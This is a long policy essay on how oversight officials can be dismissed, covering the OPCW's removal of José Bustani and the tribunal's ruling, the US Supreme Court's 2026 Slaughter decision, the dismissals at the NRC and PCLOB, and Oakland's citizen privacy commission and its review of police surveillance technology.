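In March the United States asked the Executive Council to adopt a no-confidence motion inviting Bustani to resign by the end of the month. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against it, eighteen abstained and one was absent. The motion failed because the Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, which meant 28 votes. A State Department spokesman said the vote proved that Bustani could no longer lead, while Bustani pointed out that the motion had not won even a simple majority of the Council.

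The United States then went to the Conference. Any member can call a special session if a third of the members support the request, so the defeat in the Council did not prevent one. The OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), which the United States proposed with 24 other states, gave only one reason for dismissing Bustani, "the lack of confidence" in him.

The session opened in The Hague on 21 April. The Convention required the chairman to delay the vote for 24 hours and look for a consensus. Nobody had the job of finding out whether the charges were true. The chairman did ask three ambassadors to calculate the cost of the dismissal, which they put at €217,335.12.

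The states voted on 22 April. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002) records 48 votes in favour, 7 against and 43 abstentions, with two states absent. Japan, India and most of Europe voted for dismissal. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against, and France and South Africa were among those that abstained.

The Conference needs two-thirds of members "present and voting", which excludes states that abstain. The table shows both votes under three counting rules.

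| Counting rule | Council in March: 17 in favour | Conference in April: 48 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for or against | 15 needed: passes | 37 needed: passes (the rule in force) |
| Two-thirds of states taking part, including abstainers | 27 needed: fails | 66 needed: fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | 28 needed: fails (the rule in force) | 97 needed: fails |

If the two bodies had swapped rules, the motion would have passed in the Council and failed in the Conference. A third of the member states voted to remove Bustani, and they were fewer than half of those that took part in the vote. The Conference's rule sets no minimum number of votes in favour, so two votes to one would have been enough if every other state had abstained.

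In a letter of 2 April, Bustani warned foreign ministers that abstentions would help the motion in the Conference, although they had counted against it in the Council. He would have kept his post if 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted against the motion. Some governments may have misunderstood the rule, since even Bustani's own assistant told reporters a week after the letter that dismissal needed two-thirds of the whole membership. But the letter went to every member state again before the session, so not all the abstainers can be counted as his supporters. Some may have been content to see him removed as long as they did not have to vote for it.

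The last rule in the table, two-thirds of all members, protects officials too much. Of the 145 members, 32 did not take part in the session. Another 13 took part but do not appear in the record of the vote, and some of these may have lost their votes because of unpaid dues. Dismissal would have required the votes of 97 of the remaining 100 states. Under this rule, absences could keep even a plainly corrupt Director-General in office. Two-thirds of the states taking part is a better threshold, because it counts abstentions against dismissal but not absences.

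### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes between many international organisations and their staff. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the Director-General was not a staff member and the Conference's decision was political. It also argued that a loss of confidence was an exceptional circumstance that justified ending the contract.

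The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003 rejected these arguments. The judges held that the Director-General was an international civil servant and that ending his appointment was an administrative act, even though the highest political body had done it for political reasons. They excused him for not going through the OPCW's internal appeals first, because he would have had to appeal to a council set up under his own authority, and his successor would have made the final decision.

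The tribunal rejected part of Bustani's case, finding that the United States had convened the special session properly and that the Conference had broad powers over the Secretariat. But it considered the reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague".

The tribunal mainly argued that the power to dismiss a Director-General at will would threaten the official's independence. The heads of international organisations serve fixed terms partly so that governments cannot put pressure on them, and a fixed term would not protect them if the body that appointed them could end it whenever it liked. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only if the official could mount an effective defence before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been able to do.

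The tribunal set the decision aside. Bustani had not asked for his job back, so the judges ordered the OPCW to pay him €50,000 for moral injury, €5,000 in costs, and his salary up to May 2005, less what it had already paid him on his departure. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and promised to give it to the OPCW's programme for developing countries.

In October 2003 the member states took note of the judgment and told the OPCW's lawyers to seek a settlement, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2003). The OPCW reserved the right to ask the tribunal to review the damages if the talks failed.

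### Why compensation did not restore independence

The money came too late to affect who ran the OPCW. The Conference had appointed Rogelio Pfirter in July 2002 for a full four-year term. Bustani had not asked to be reinstated, and reinstating him would have meant removing Pfirter, who had done nothing wrong.

The award also penalized the OPCW rather than the states that had voted for the dismissal. All member states fund the OPCW, including Brazil and the others that had voted against. The award was also small. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) set Pfirter's net base salary at about $143,000 a year. If Bustani earned roughly the same, three years' pay came to about $430,000 before allowances, much less than the €6 million in dues that the United States had yet to pay. A government determined to remove an official will not be deterred by its share of that sum.

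Most importantly, paying Bustani's salary did nothing for the states that rely on inspectors' findings. The ban on outside influence exists for their benefit, so that inspectors treat every country alike. Bustani's successors knew that a large contributor had brought about a dismissal in three months, and that the legal remedy had taken over a year. Bustani told Mother Jones (2002) that changes under way at the OPCW would turn the Director-General into a "mere figurehead". He was not a neutral witness, and the change he feared would be hard to detect from outside, because a cautious Director-General leaves little evidence of the inspections he decided not to press for.

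The judgment has some deterrent value, but only if governments care about losing in court. Governments now know that a bare statement of lost confidence is unlikely to survive a legal challenge, and an official under threat can cite the ruling before a vote.

### A similar gap at the Atomic Energy Agency

The founding Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, has much the same omission, as it names no grounds or procedure for dismissing the Director General. The Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, in which all members sit. The Statute bars the Director General from taking outside instructions but places the office under the Board's authority and control, which governments could cite as an implied power to dismiss. The Board settles most questions by a simple majority of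 members present and voting, although it can decide that a category of questions needs two-thirds. Unless it did so for dismissals, an IAEA head might be easier to remove than Bustani was.

The Statute is much more specific about disciplining states. The General Conference may suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute, but only if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of the members present and voting agree. Two bodies therefore consider the case against a state, but the Statute gives an accused Director General no equivalent protection.

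### Clauses that would have changed the outcome

If the Convention had allowed dismissal only for serious misconduct or incapacity, complaints about Bustani's management style or his plans for fighting terrorism would have been irrelevant. The United States could still have relied on the alleged punitive inspections and the private offer, but it would have had to prove them, and its case might have been stronger as a result.

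A right to a hearing would have added little by itself, because Bustani had already written to foreign ministers, answered the charges in detail and addressed the Conference before it voted. But the governments could remove him without deciding whether the charges were true, and some of them were worried about the budget.

An independent finding of fact would have mattered more. Investigators could have checked the audits, compared the inspection plans with the alleged threats, and established who wrote the document of 5 April. Bustani offered such an inquiry, but the United States could decline it. A charter could make the inquiry compulsory and forbid a vote until the investigators have reported. It would also need to set a deadline for the inquiry, and perhaps allow the official to be suspended on full pay, because an organisation short of money cannot spend a year under a leader whom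 its largest contributor refuses to deal with.

The simplest change would have been to require the Council's recommendation before the Conference could remove a Director-General, as was already required for appointing one. The Conference dismissed Bustani without a recommendation. If it had needed one, the campaign to remove him would probably have stopped in March, when a Council vote merely to invite him to resign fell 11 short of the 28 needed.

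None of these clauses would have dealt with the threat to withhold money. Under the Convention, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount due for the previous two full years, so a large contributor can withhold more than a year's dues and still vote on whether to dismiss the Director-General.

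## US regulators: removal for cause and its end in 2026

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not specify when its members may dismiss a Director-General, American statutes set standard grounds for removing agency heads for most of the twentieth century. When Congress founded the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It later gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of other agencies.

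The removal-for-cause clause usually came with other safeguards. The FTC, for example, has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A new president could name the chair at once but had to wait for vacancies to replace the other commissioners. In the meantime, members from the other party could read the commission's files, vote and publish dissents.

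In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the FTC's for-cause removal clause. The Court's reasoning casts doubt on most other such clauses, including the one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### How the clause survived in 1935

The Supreme Court first upheld the clause in a case about William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who helped to run the FTC and had publicly called it "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), writes that Humphrey seems to have owed his seat on the commission to party loyalty, and perhaps to his links with lumber companies that the FTC had investigated.

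President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a commissioner who supported the New Deal, his programme of economic reform. When Humphrey refused to resign, Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had ruled that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In *Humphrey's Executor* the justices unanimously held that the FTC was different because it filled in the details of laws that Congress had passed and judged cases. They called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the FTC held no part of the executive power. They also reasoned that officials cannot be relied on to stay independent of someone who can dismiss them at will. The tribunal that heard José Bustani's case against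 the OPCW reasoned in much the same way in 2003.

### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025, he dismissed her and Alvaro Bedoya, the only other Democrat on the commission. He told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

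A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. The appeals court refused to suspend the order because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same clause. The Supreme Court suspended the order, took the case, and ruled 6–3 for Trump on 29 June 2026.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, based his argument on the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. The president needs other officials to help carry out the laws, he reasoned, but the power they use still belongs to the president. If they could use it against the president's wishes and keep their jobs, voters would have nobody to hold responsible. Roberts concluded that the president must be able to dismiss them at will.

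Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the First Congress set up the first executive departments and chose wording that assumed the president already had the power to dismiss their heads. He then turned to the FTC's work, which includes writing rules with the force of law, deciding cases in-house and suing companies, sometimes for billions of dollars. He considered all of this work executive, which removed the main premise of *Humphrey's Executor*, and the Court overruled what remained of it.

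Slaughter's lawyers had argued that Congress should be free to restrict removals when it had reasonable grounds. Roberts replied that this would let Congress put the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Commerce and most of the Department of Justice beyond the president's control. He added that agencies shielded from the president remain subject to politics because they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

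Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters. The Constitution does not mention removal, apart from impeachment, and she read the debates of 1789 as settling only whether the president had the power to remove officials, not whether Congress could limit it. More than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies with protected members, and none had vetoed a law creating one. She added that presidents already had a good deal of influence over the FTC. They named its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job, and its priorities had changed from one administration to the next.

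Her most practical objection was that the other safeguards depend on the removal clause. The FTC's statute limits each party to three commissioners but does not require that anyone from another party have a seat. A president can therefore dismiss the opposition's members and leave their seats empty. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that only Republicans remained on the FTC after the two dismissals.

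The majority has the better argument about broad policy. Voters who dislike a president's approach to mergers can vote for someone else, while few could name an FTC commissioner. But an election is a poor check on how an agency treats one company or one critic. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, imagined a business that falls out of favour with the White House and faces an investigation by one agency, a new rule from a second and a prosecution based on a third agency's rule. Commissioners who could be removed only for cause could have refused to take part.

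### Why the Federal Reserve kept its clause

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while her own lawsuit continued. Trump had declared her removed in an August 2025 letter. Unlike his message to Slaughter, the letter alleged misconduct, namely that Cook might have made false statements on mortgage agreements.

The law firm Paul Weiss explains in a note on the two decisions that the Court first had to decide what "cause" means in the Federal Reserve's statute. Roberts held that it must imply unfitness for the post, and that wanting a "more congenial" governor is not enough. Before removing a governor, the president must also explain the evidence, provide some way to respond and set a deadline for doing so. Cook had received none of this, so the Court thought she would probably win. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows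 Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes Roberts as writing that accepting the government's arguments would "in effect transform the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection into at ...".

These requirements are less strict than the independent hearing the tribunal wanted in Bustani's case, because they could let the president judge the governor's reply. Courts can then review the decision.

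The Court relied on history to explain why the Federal Reserve's clause was constitutional when the FTC's was not. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, influenced monetary policy without being fully under presidential control, and the Court saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in Cook's case, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the same principle should not protect other agencies, and how closely an agency would have to resemble the early banks.

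Technology regulators have almost no chance of passing the historical test, because the founders left no tradition of independent bodies for nuclear reactors or electronic surveillance. The proposed board over a US government AI project would face the same obstacle if it held executive power.

### What the Court left undecided

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling formally covers only FTC commissioners. But the reasoning extends to most regulators, because they carry out mandates from Congress against private parties, and the Court said that any agency doing so exercises executive power.

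Roberts did not decide whether Congress may restrict the removal of judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint. The ABA Journal quotes Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, who was struck that the opinion refers so broadly to the president's "subordinates" and does not discuss civil servants, whom older decisions still protect.

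Another open question concerns bodies that only investigate and report. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. He wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. This passage could be important for oversight councils, which often cannot give orders.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

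Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 by splitting up an agency that had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The NRC licenses reactors, writes safety rules and fines operators who break them. The president appoints its five members for staggered five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The statute allows the president to remove them only on the same three grounds that apply to FTC commissioners. It also gives every commissioner an equal vote and full access to the information needed for the job, so a chair who is close to the White House cannot lawfully withhold that information from the others.

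The commission's own inspector general can examine its records, investigate staff and commissioners, and report to Congress, but cannot cancel a licence or discipline a commissioner. In 2011 the inspector general reported that the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had broken no law but had not been open with his colleagues about his plan to stop reviewing a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The other four commissioners complained to the White House about him later that year. President Obama did not dismiss Jaczko, who announced his resignation in 2012.

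The inspector general's report gave Congress and the other commissioners evidence they could use against a domineering chairman. Such a report would be less useful against pressure from the White House, because the president appoints the inspector general and may dismiss him or her after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. The law does not specify grounds for dismissal, so the notice gives Congress a chance to protest but no power to prevent it.

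In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under President Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction. That is a policy reason, not one of the three statutory grounds for removal. Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

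*Humphrey's Executor* was still in force when Hanson lost his post. But the Supreme Court had just allowed Trump to keep Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, out of office while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service says that order appeared to signal that the precedent no longer protected agencies with executive power.

After *Slaughter*, a commissioner in Hanson's position would have very little chance of reinstatement. The Court has not ruled on the NRC's removal clause, but the NRC makes rules and enforces them against companies, as the FTC does. Sotomayor named it among the commissions now likely to become purely executive agencies. Its statute still sets five-year terms and limits each party to three seats, but a commissioner who votes against a reactor can no longer count on finishing the term.

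It will be hard to tell whether this makes reactors less safe because, as at the OPCW, there is little record when an official drops an objection to avoid dismissal. Faster licensing would not prove that commissioners had given in to pressure, since some of the NRC's delays may have been unnecessary. Better evidence would be cases where the technical staff recommended a condition and the commissioners removed it without a convincing explanation.

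### The board that reviews surveillance

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an oversight council for the government's counterterrorism programmes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* describes its task as ensuring that officials give proper weight to privacy and civil liberties. Unlike the FTC and the NRC, which regulate companies, the PCLOB reviews agencies that work for the president, who can dismiss the board's members.

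The board's members and staff can see relevant files from any executive agency, including classified ones, and can interview officials. They can also ask the attorney general to subpoena a private company. The board cannot stop a programme, so its influence depends on its advice to agencies and its regular reports to Congress. It publishes these reports as far as secrecy allows.

In January 2014, the board concluded that the National Security Agency lacked a sound legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the programme the following year. The board's conclusion carried weight because it had read secret files that most critics could not see. The board was not solely responsible for the change, however, because the public knew about the programme only from documents that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked in 2013.

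The PCLOB has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. Members serve six-year terms. They may stay for up to a year after a term expires, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In January 2025 Trump dismissed all three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

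The board needs three members for a quorum. Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* explains that the board could not take on new projects without a quorum. According to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025), members had been reviewing a report on facial recognition at airports and preparing the board's half-yearly report to Congress. Williams and the staff could continue work the board had already approved, advise agencies and publish under their own names, but they could not adopt a report on the board's behalf.

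### A lawsuit over a missing sentence

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. The PCLOB's statute sets a term of office but names no grounds for removal, which was the main difficulty in their case. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour on 21 May, inferring from the board's structure and purpose that Congress had meant to protect its members. He wrote that an unlimited power of dismissal would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

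His inference had some support. In 1958 the Supreme Court had protected a member of a war claims commission from removal, even though the commission's statute did not restrict it. Courts had also long assumed that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission could be dismissed only for cause, although no statute says so.

The government took the opposite view, arguing that Congress had rewritten the board's statute in 2007 without including any clear protection against removal, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges accepted much the same reasoning in July when they suspended Walton's ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated* reports their view that a statute must restrict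 removal explicitly.

Later that month, the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. In October, the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). No later ruling in the PCLOB case has been found.

Because of the delay, Felten cannot return to his seat even if he wins. He could have stayed until 29 January 2026 at the latest, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

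If the case resumes, LeBlanc will have to show that the statute protects him from removal and that this protection is constitutional. *Slaughter* makes the constitutional argument harder because the board is part of the executive branch. But the board does not regulate private parties, and its work resembles the investigating and reporting that Roberts distinguished from executive power. Even if the judges accept that argument, LeBlanc could still lose because the statute does not expressly protect board members from removal.

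The constitutional argument for dismissal at will also fits the PCLOB badly. A president who removes an FTC commissioner is an elected official disciplining someone with power over the public, but a PCLOB member's job is to examine the government the president heads. Voters cannot hold a president responsible for a secret programme they have never heard of, and the board exists partly to tell Congress and the public about such programmes.

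### When a quorum protects and when it silences

The dismissals affected the three bodies differently, even though the NRC and the PCLOB have the same quorum.

| Body | Members needed for a quorum | Members left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | A majority of those in office | Two after the March 2025 dismissals | Continued to make decisions |
| NRC | Three | Four after Hanson's dismissal, then three within weeks | Continued to make decisions, with nobody to spare |
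| PCLOB | Three | One after the January 2025 dismissals | Could not start projects or adopt reports |

A quorum requirement protects members from dismissal only if the president wants the body to act. Trump wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve reactors faster. In the summer of 2025, after one commissioner's term had expired, dismissing another would have left the commission unable to vote. This gave the two remaining Democrats some protection, although no direct evidence shows that the quorum requirement kept them in office.

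This protection lasts only until three members of the president's party have seats on the NRC. They then form a quorum by themselves, and the president can dismiss the others without stopping its work. A quorum of four would prevent this, because no party may hold more than three seats. The president would need at least one commissioner from outside the party, and the Senate would have more bargaining power over nominations.

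A higher quorum would make matters worse at the PCLOB. A president who does not want surveillance reviewed benefits when the board cannot meet, and would need to dismiss fewer members to bring that about. The FTC's flexible rule lets the commission keep working but gives minority members no protection, since the quorum shrinks with every dismissal.

Drafters could set different quorums for different powers. An invented clause for a body that both regulates companies and reviews government programmes might read:

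> Four members must take part in any decision to grant a licence, make a rule or impose a penalty. Any member in office may demand documents, interview officials and report findings to Congress under their own name.

Under this clause, a president who dismissed most of the members could not use the body's coercive powers, but a single remaining member could still investigate. The clause would not help if that member were loyal to the president or if every seat were empty. If members can report only under their own names, one loyalist at least cannot clear a programme on behalf of the whole board.

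### What Congress can still write into a statute

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that *Slaughter* appears to leave to Congress. These tools can restrain a president indirectly, but they do not restore commissioners' protection from removal without cause.

The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, which encourages presidents to choose someone acceptable to a majority of senators. Congress could also require confirmation for lower-ranking officers. But a refusal cannot bring back a dismissed member. It leaves the seat empty, which puts little pressure on a president who is content with the vacancy. A Senate controlled by the president's party also may not want to apply pressure.

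When an agency has a fixed quorum, the Senate can prevent it from acting at all by refusing to confirm nominees. This harms the people who need the agency. A reactor operator may wait for a licence, and residents near a plant may wait for a safety rule, while the president and the Senate argue about a nominee.

Congress could also require more than a simple majority for important decisions. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes gives the minority a veto if it stays united. The wording matters as much as it did at the OPCW. If the statute requires four-fifths of those voting, the president can dismiss both minority members and the remaining three can pass anything unanimously. Requiring four votes prevents those three from making important decisions alone. The drawback is that the minority can also block an urgently needed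 rule or the repeal of one that no longer works.

Mandatory procedures apply no matter who runs the agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version, and a court can strike down a rule that lacks a reasoned basis. If the NRC weakened a safety standard under political pressure, opponents could use its own technical record against it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable procedural rules like these. But the procedures slow sound decisions as well as bad ones, and a determined president can follow every step and still get the desired result. They are also less effective against an agency that stops enforcing its rules.

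The most drastic option is for Congress to take powers back, by abolishing an agency, dividing its work among others or narrowing what it may do. Abolishing the NRC, for example, would leave reactors running without their regulator. A president would probably veto a law taking powers back, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet, because Congress may now need a supermajority to retrieve powers it gave away by simple majority. Congress could use its control of the budget instead, but cutting the NRC's money would leave fewer people to inspect reactors.

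A more promising option for oversight councils is for Congress to move a body like the PCLOB out of the executive branch and have it report to Congress. Roberts left room for agencies that assist the legislature, so the members could then have secure terms, but the body could not give orders to companies or agencies. It might also lose some of its access to secret files, since a president would probably resist opening them to an agency of Congress.

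## Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission: residents review police technology

Oakland, a Californian city across the bay from San Francisco, has a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine unpaid residents. City departments must bring it their plans for cameras, licence plate readers and similar tools before the city buys anything, whereas the PCLOB mostly examines surveillance programmes that are already running. The commission advises the elected city council, which makes the decision.

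### A surveillance hub for the whole city

In 2013 Oakland planned to expand the Domain Awareness Center, a federally funded security system for its port and airport, to the rest of the city. The Oaklandside, a local news site, describes a hub that would have combined more than 700 cameras, some in schools and public housing, with plate readers, gunshot detectors and facial recognition software. The plan came to light around the time of Edward Snowden's leaks. According to the Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance*, lawyers, community groups and residents organised as Oakland Privacy to oppose it. The council eventually confined the system to the port and airport.

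The council also asked a temporary citizens' committee to write privacy rules for what was left of the center. In recommendations published by the City of Oakland, the committee went further and proposed making violations a misdemeanour and letting injured people sue. Oakland City Council's *Resolution No. 85638 C.M.S* (2015) set a privacy policy for the center but left penalties and lawsuits for a later ordinance.

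In January 2016 the council created the permanent commission. The commission first advised on a few existing policies, such as those for the center and infrared cameras. It then spent 18 months drafting an ordinance for all surveillance technology, which the council passed unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018).

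The ordinance does not cover the port, where the dispute began. This is because the city charter gives a separate board exclusive control of the port, as the City of Oakland (2017) explained in a staff report on the draft.

### From grant application to annual report

The steps below follow Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), which revised the 2018 text. They apply to every city department and almost any device or software that collects information about identifiable people.

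1. Notice: staff tell the commission's chair before they apply for a grant or invite proposals from companies.
2. Impact report: staff describe how the tool works, what it costs, how it could harm civil liberties, what other governments have experienced with it, and why each alternative is inadequate.
3. Use policy: staff set out who may use the data and for what, how long the city keeps it, who else may see it and what happens to people who break the rules. The policy is legally enforceable.
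4. Commission review: the commission advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If it gives no advice within 90 days, staff may go to the council without it.
5. Council vote: the council decides at a public meeting. To approve the tool, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
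6. Annual report: staff report on how they used the tool, whom they shared data with, complaints, audits, breaches, costs and results. The commission gives its advice, and the council decides again whether the benefits justify the costs.

In an emergency, or at an event with more than 10,000 people, the police may use an unapproved tool and report to the commission afterwards. The ordinance also bans facial recognition and predictive policing software outright, protects whistleblowers and voids secrecy agreements with suppliers.

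Anyone may ask a court to enforce the ordinance or a use policy. A person whose data the city handled unlawfully can claim actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. The city must pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. Lawsuits do not need the commission's permission, so people could still sue if every seat on the commission were empty.

The commission has no say in whether officials keep their jobs. The city handles employees who break the rules through its own disciplinary process, which can lead to retraining, suspension or dismissal. The council must consider the commission's advice before it votes, but it can reject that advice without a special majority. The Venice Commission recommends a duty to reply to such advice, but the ordinance does not impose one.

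### Nine volunteers and one part-time official

The mayor, the at-large council member and the seven district council members each fill one seat on the commission. A politician who wanted a friendlier commission would therefore need help from several colleagues, but any one of these officials can weaken it by leaving a seat empty.

The City of Oakland sought commissioners with relevant experience rather than randomly chosen residents. An early city report lists several kinds, including law enforcement work with surveillance equipment, auditing, computer security and campaigning for open government. In 2021 the members included a manager at Facebook and a former chief technology officer of San Francisco. Such members can read a software contract critically, and their careers do not depend on the police.

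The commissioners lacked time and help. The Oaklandside reported in 2021 that the commission had no lawyer and no investigator. Its only city employee was Joe DeVries, the chief privacy officer, who had other duties, while Seattle had three full-time employees working on its surveillance ordinance. Oakland's staff had predicted in 2017 that the work would lighten after the first round of reviews, but by August 2021 two commissioners were privately asking the chair, Brian Hofer, whether they should resign in protest.

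Vacancies made it harder for the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission to reach a quorum, which is five members even when some of its nine seats are empty. The commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) list the District 5 seat as vacant in October 2023. That seat was also vacant in May 2025, and by September 2025 the District 1 seat was vacant too, according to the commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

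If Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission cannot meet for lack of a quorum, the 90 days run out and the police can take their proposal to the council without the commission's advice. A council member who is frustrated with the commission has little to lose by leaving a seat vacant, so the quorum rule does not protect members as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's can.

### Plate-reader records that never arrived

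The commission's early record was good. At its second meeting, in 2016, a deputy police chief explained in public for the first time how the department used cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone tower to locate phones. The police had used them since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission looked into police help with a 2017 raid by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and uncovered a little-known agreement with the agency. The council later ended that agreement. In October 2020, the commission recommended a policy for the police laboratory's DNA equipment, and the council adopted it two months later.

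The city does not seem to publish how often the council has followed the commission's advice. In these examples, the council accepted conditions on tools that the police could keep using, and ended an agreement that had become an embarrassment. It found advice to take a tool away from the police harder to accept.

In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the use of licence plate readers for two years. The police had 35 readers on patrol cars, comparing every plate they passed with lists of wanted vehicles. A 2016 policy provided for audits, but Hofer, the commission's chair, had been trying to get the records since 2019 without success. The department had told him to file a public records request.

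The council's Public Safety Committee ordered the police to hand over the documents but did not suspend the readers. In August 2021 the department produced reports for 2019 and 2020. It admitted that it had carried out no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. The documents showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans, beyond what the policy allowed. The department also acknowledged keeping data for two years, although its own limit was six months.

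Hofer sued the city in September 2021, both as a private citizen and as head of a nonprofit group, Secure Justice. He asked the court to order the city to release the records and delete the old scans. DeVries did not think anyone was deliberately obstructing the commission and blamed misunderstandings about what departments had to submit. Misunderstandings may explain the early delays, but they are a weak excuse for the police never doing three years of audits they had promised.

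There seems to be no published account of how the case ended. The plate-reader policy was on the commission's agenda again in October 2022 (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2022), and the council approved a version in July 2024. The police now keep scans for 30 days, down from two years, unless they need them as evidence. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to this change, because the department also began using a new camera system in July 2024.

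### The Flock contract

The new cameras came from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Oakland's police operated 290 of them, but the California Highway Patrol owned them and held the contract. As that contract neared its end, the police proposed their own two-year agreement for $2.25 million. They also wanted 40 cameras that can pan, tilt and zoom, live feeds volunteered by owners of private security cameras, and a cloud database called FlockOS to combine all the data.

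The camera policy was on the commission's agenda by May 2025 (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, *Regular Meeting Agenda*, May 2025), but the commission did not vote until October. More than 90 days had passed, so the police either submitted the formal documents later or chose to wait for the commission's advice.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Privacy Advisory Commission | 4–2 to advise against the policy |
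| 18 November 2025 | Public Safety Committee (four council members) | 2–2, so the motion failed |
| 16 December 2025 | Full city council | 7–1 to approve |

Oakland's Public Safety Committee voted down the police plan to expand Flock cameras in November, but the full city council never rejected it. Early reports disagreed about which body had voted. KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate* correctly refers to a committee in its headline, but its text says that the city council turned the police down. The City of Oakland listed the November item for the Public Safety Committee, and its *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement* shows the item on the full council's agenda in December.

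Piedmont Exedra reports that after the tie, the Rules and Legislation Committee scheduled the plan for a vote of the full council, surprising many people who had expected an amended proposal to return to the committee that had tied. Rowena Brown, one of the Rules and Legislation Committee's four members, had voted against the plan in November. She and Charlene Wang then proposed amendments with stricter safeguards against sharing data outside California and five independent audits over the two-year contract.

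The council heard 145 speakers before it voted. Brown supported the amended plan, and Carroll Fife was the only member who opposed it, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. The resolution also waived the usual competitive bidding. Without rival bids, it is hard to be sure that the plan meets the ordinance's requirement that no less intrusive alternative would work as well.

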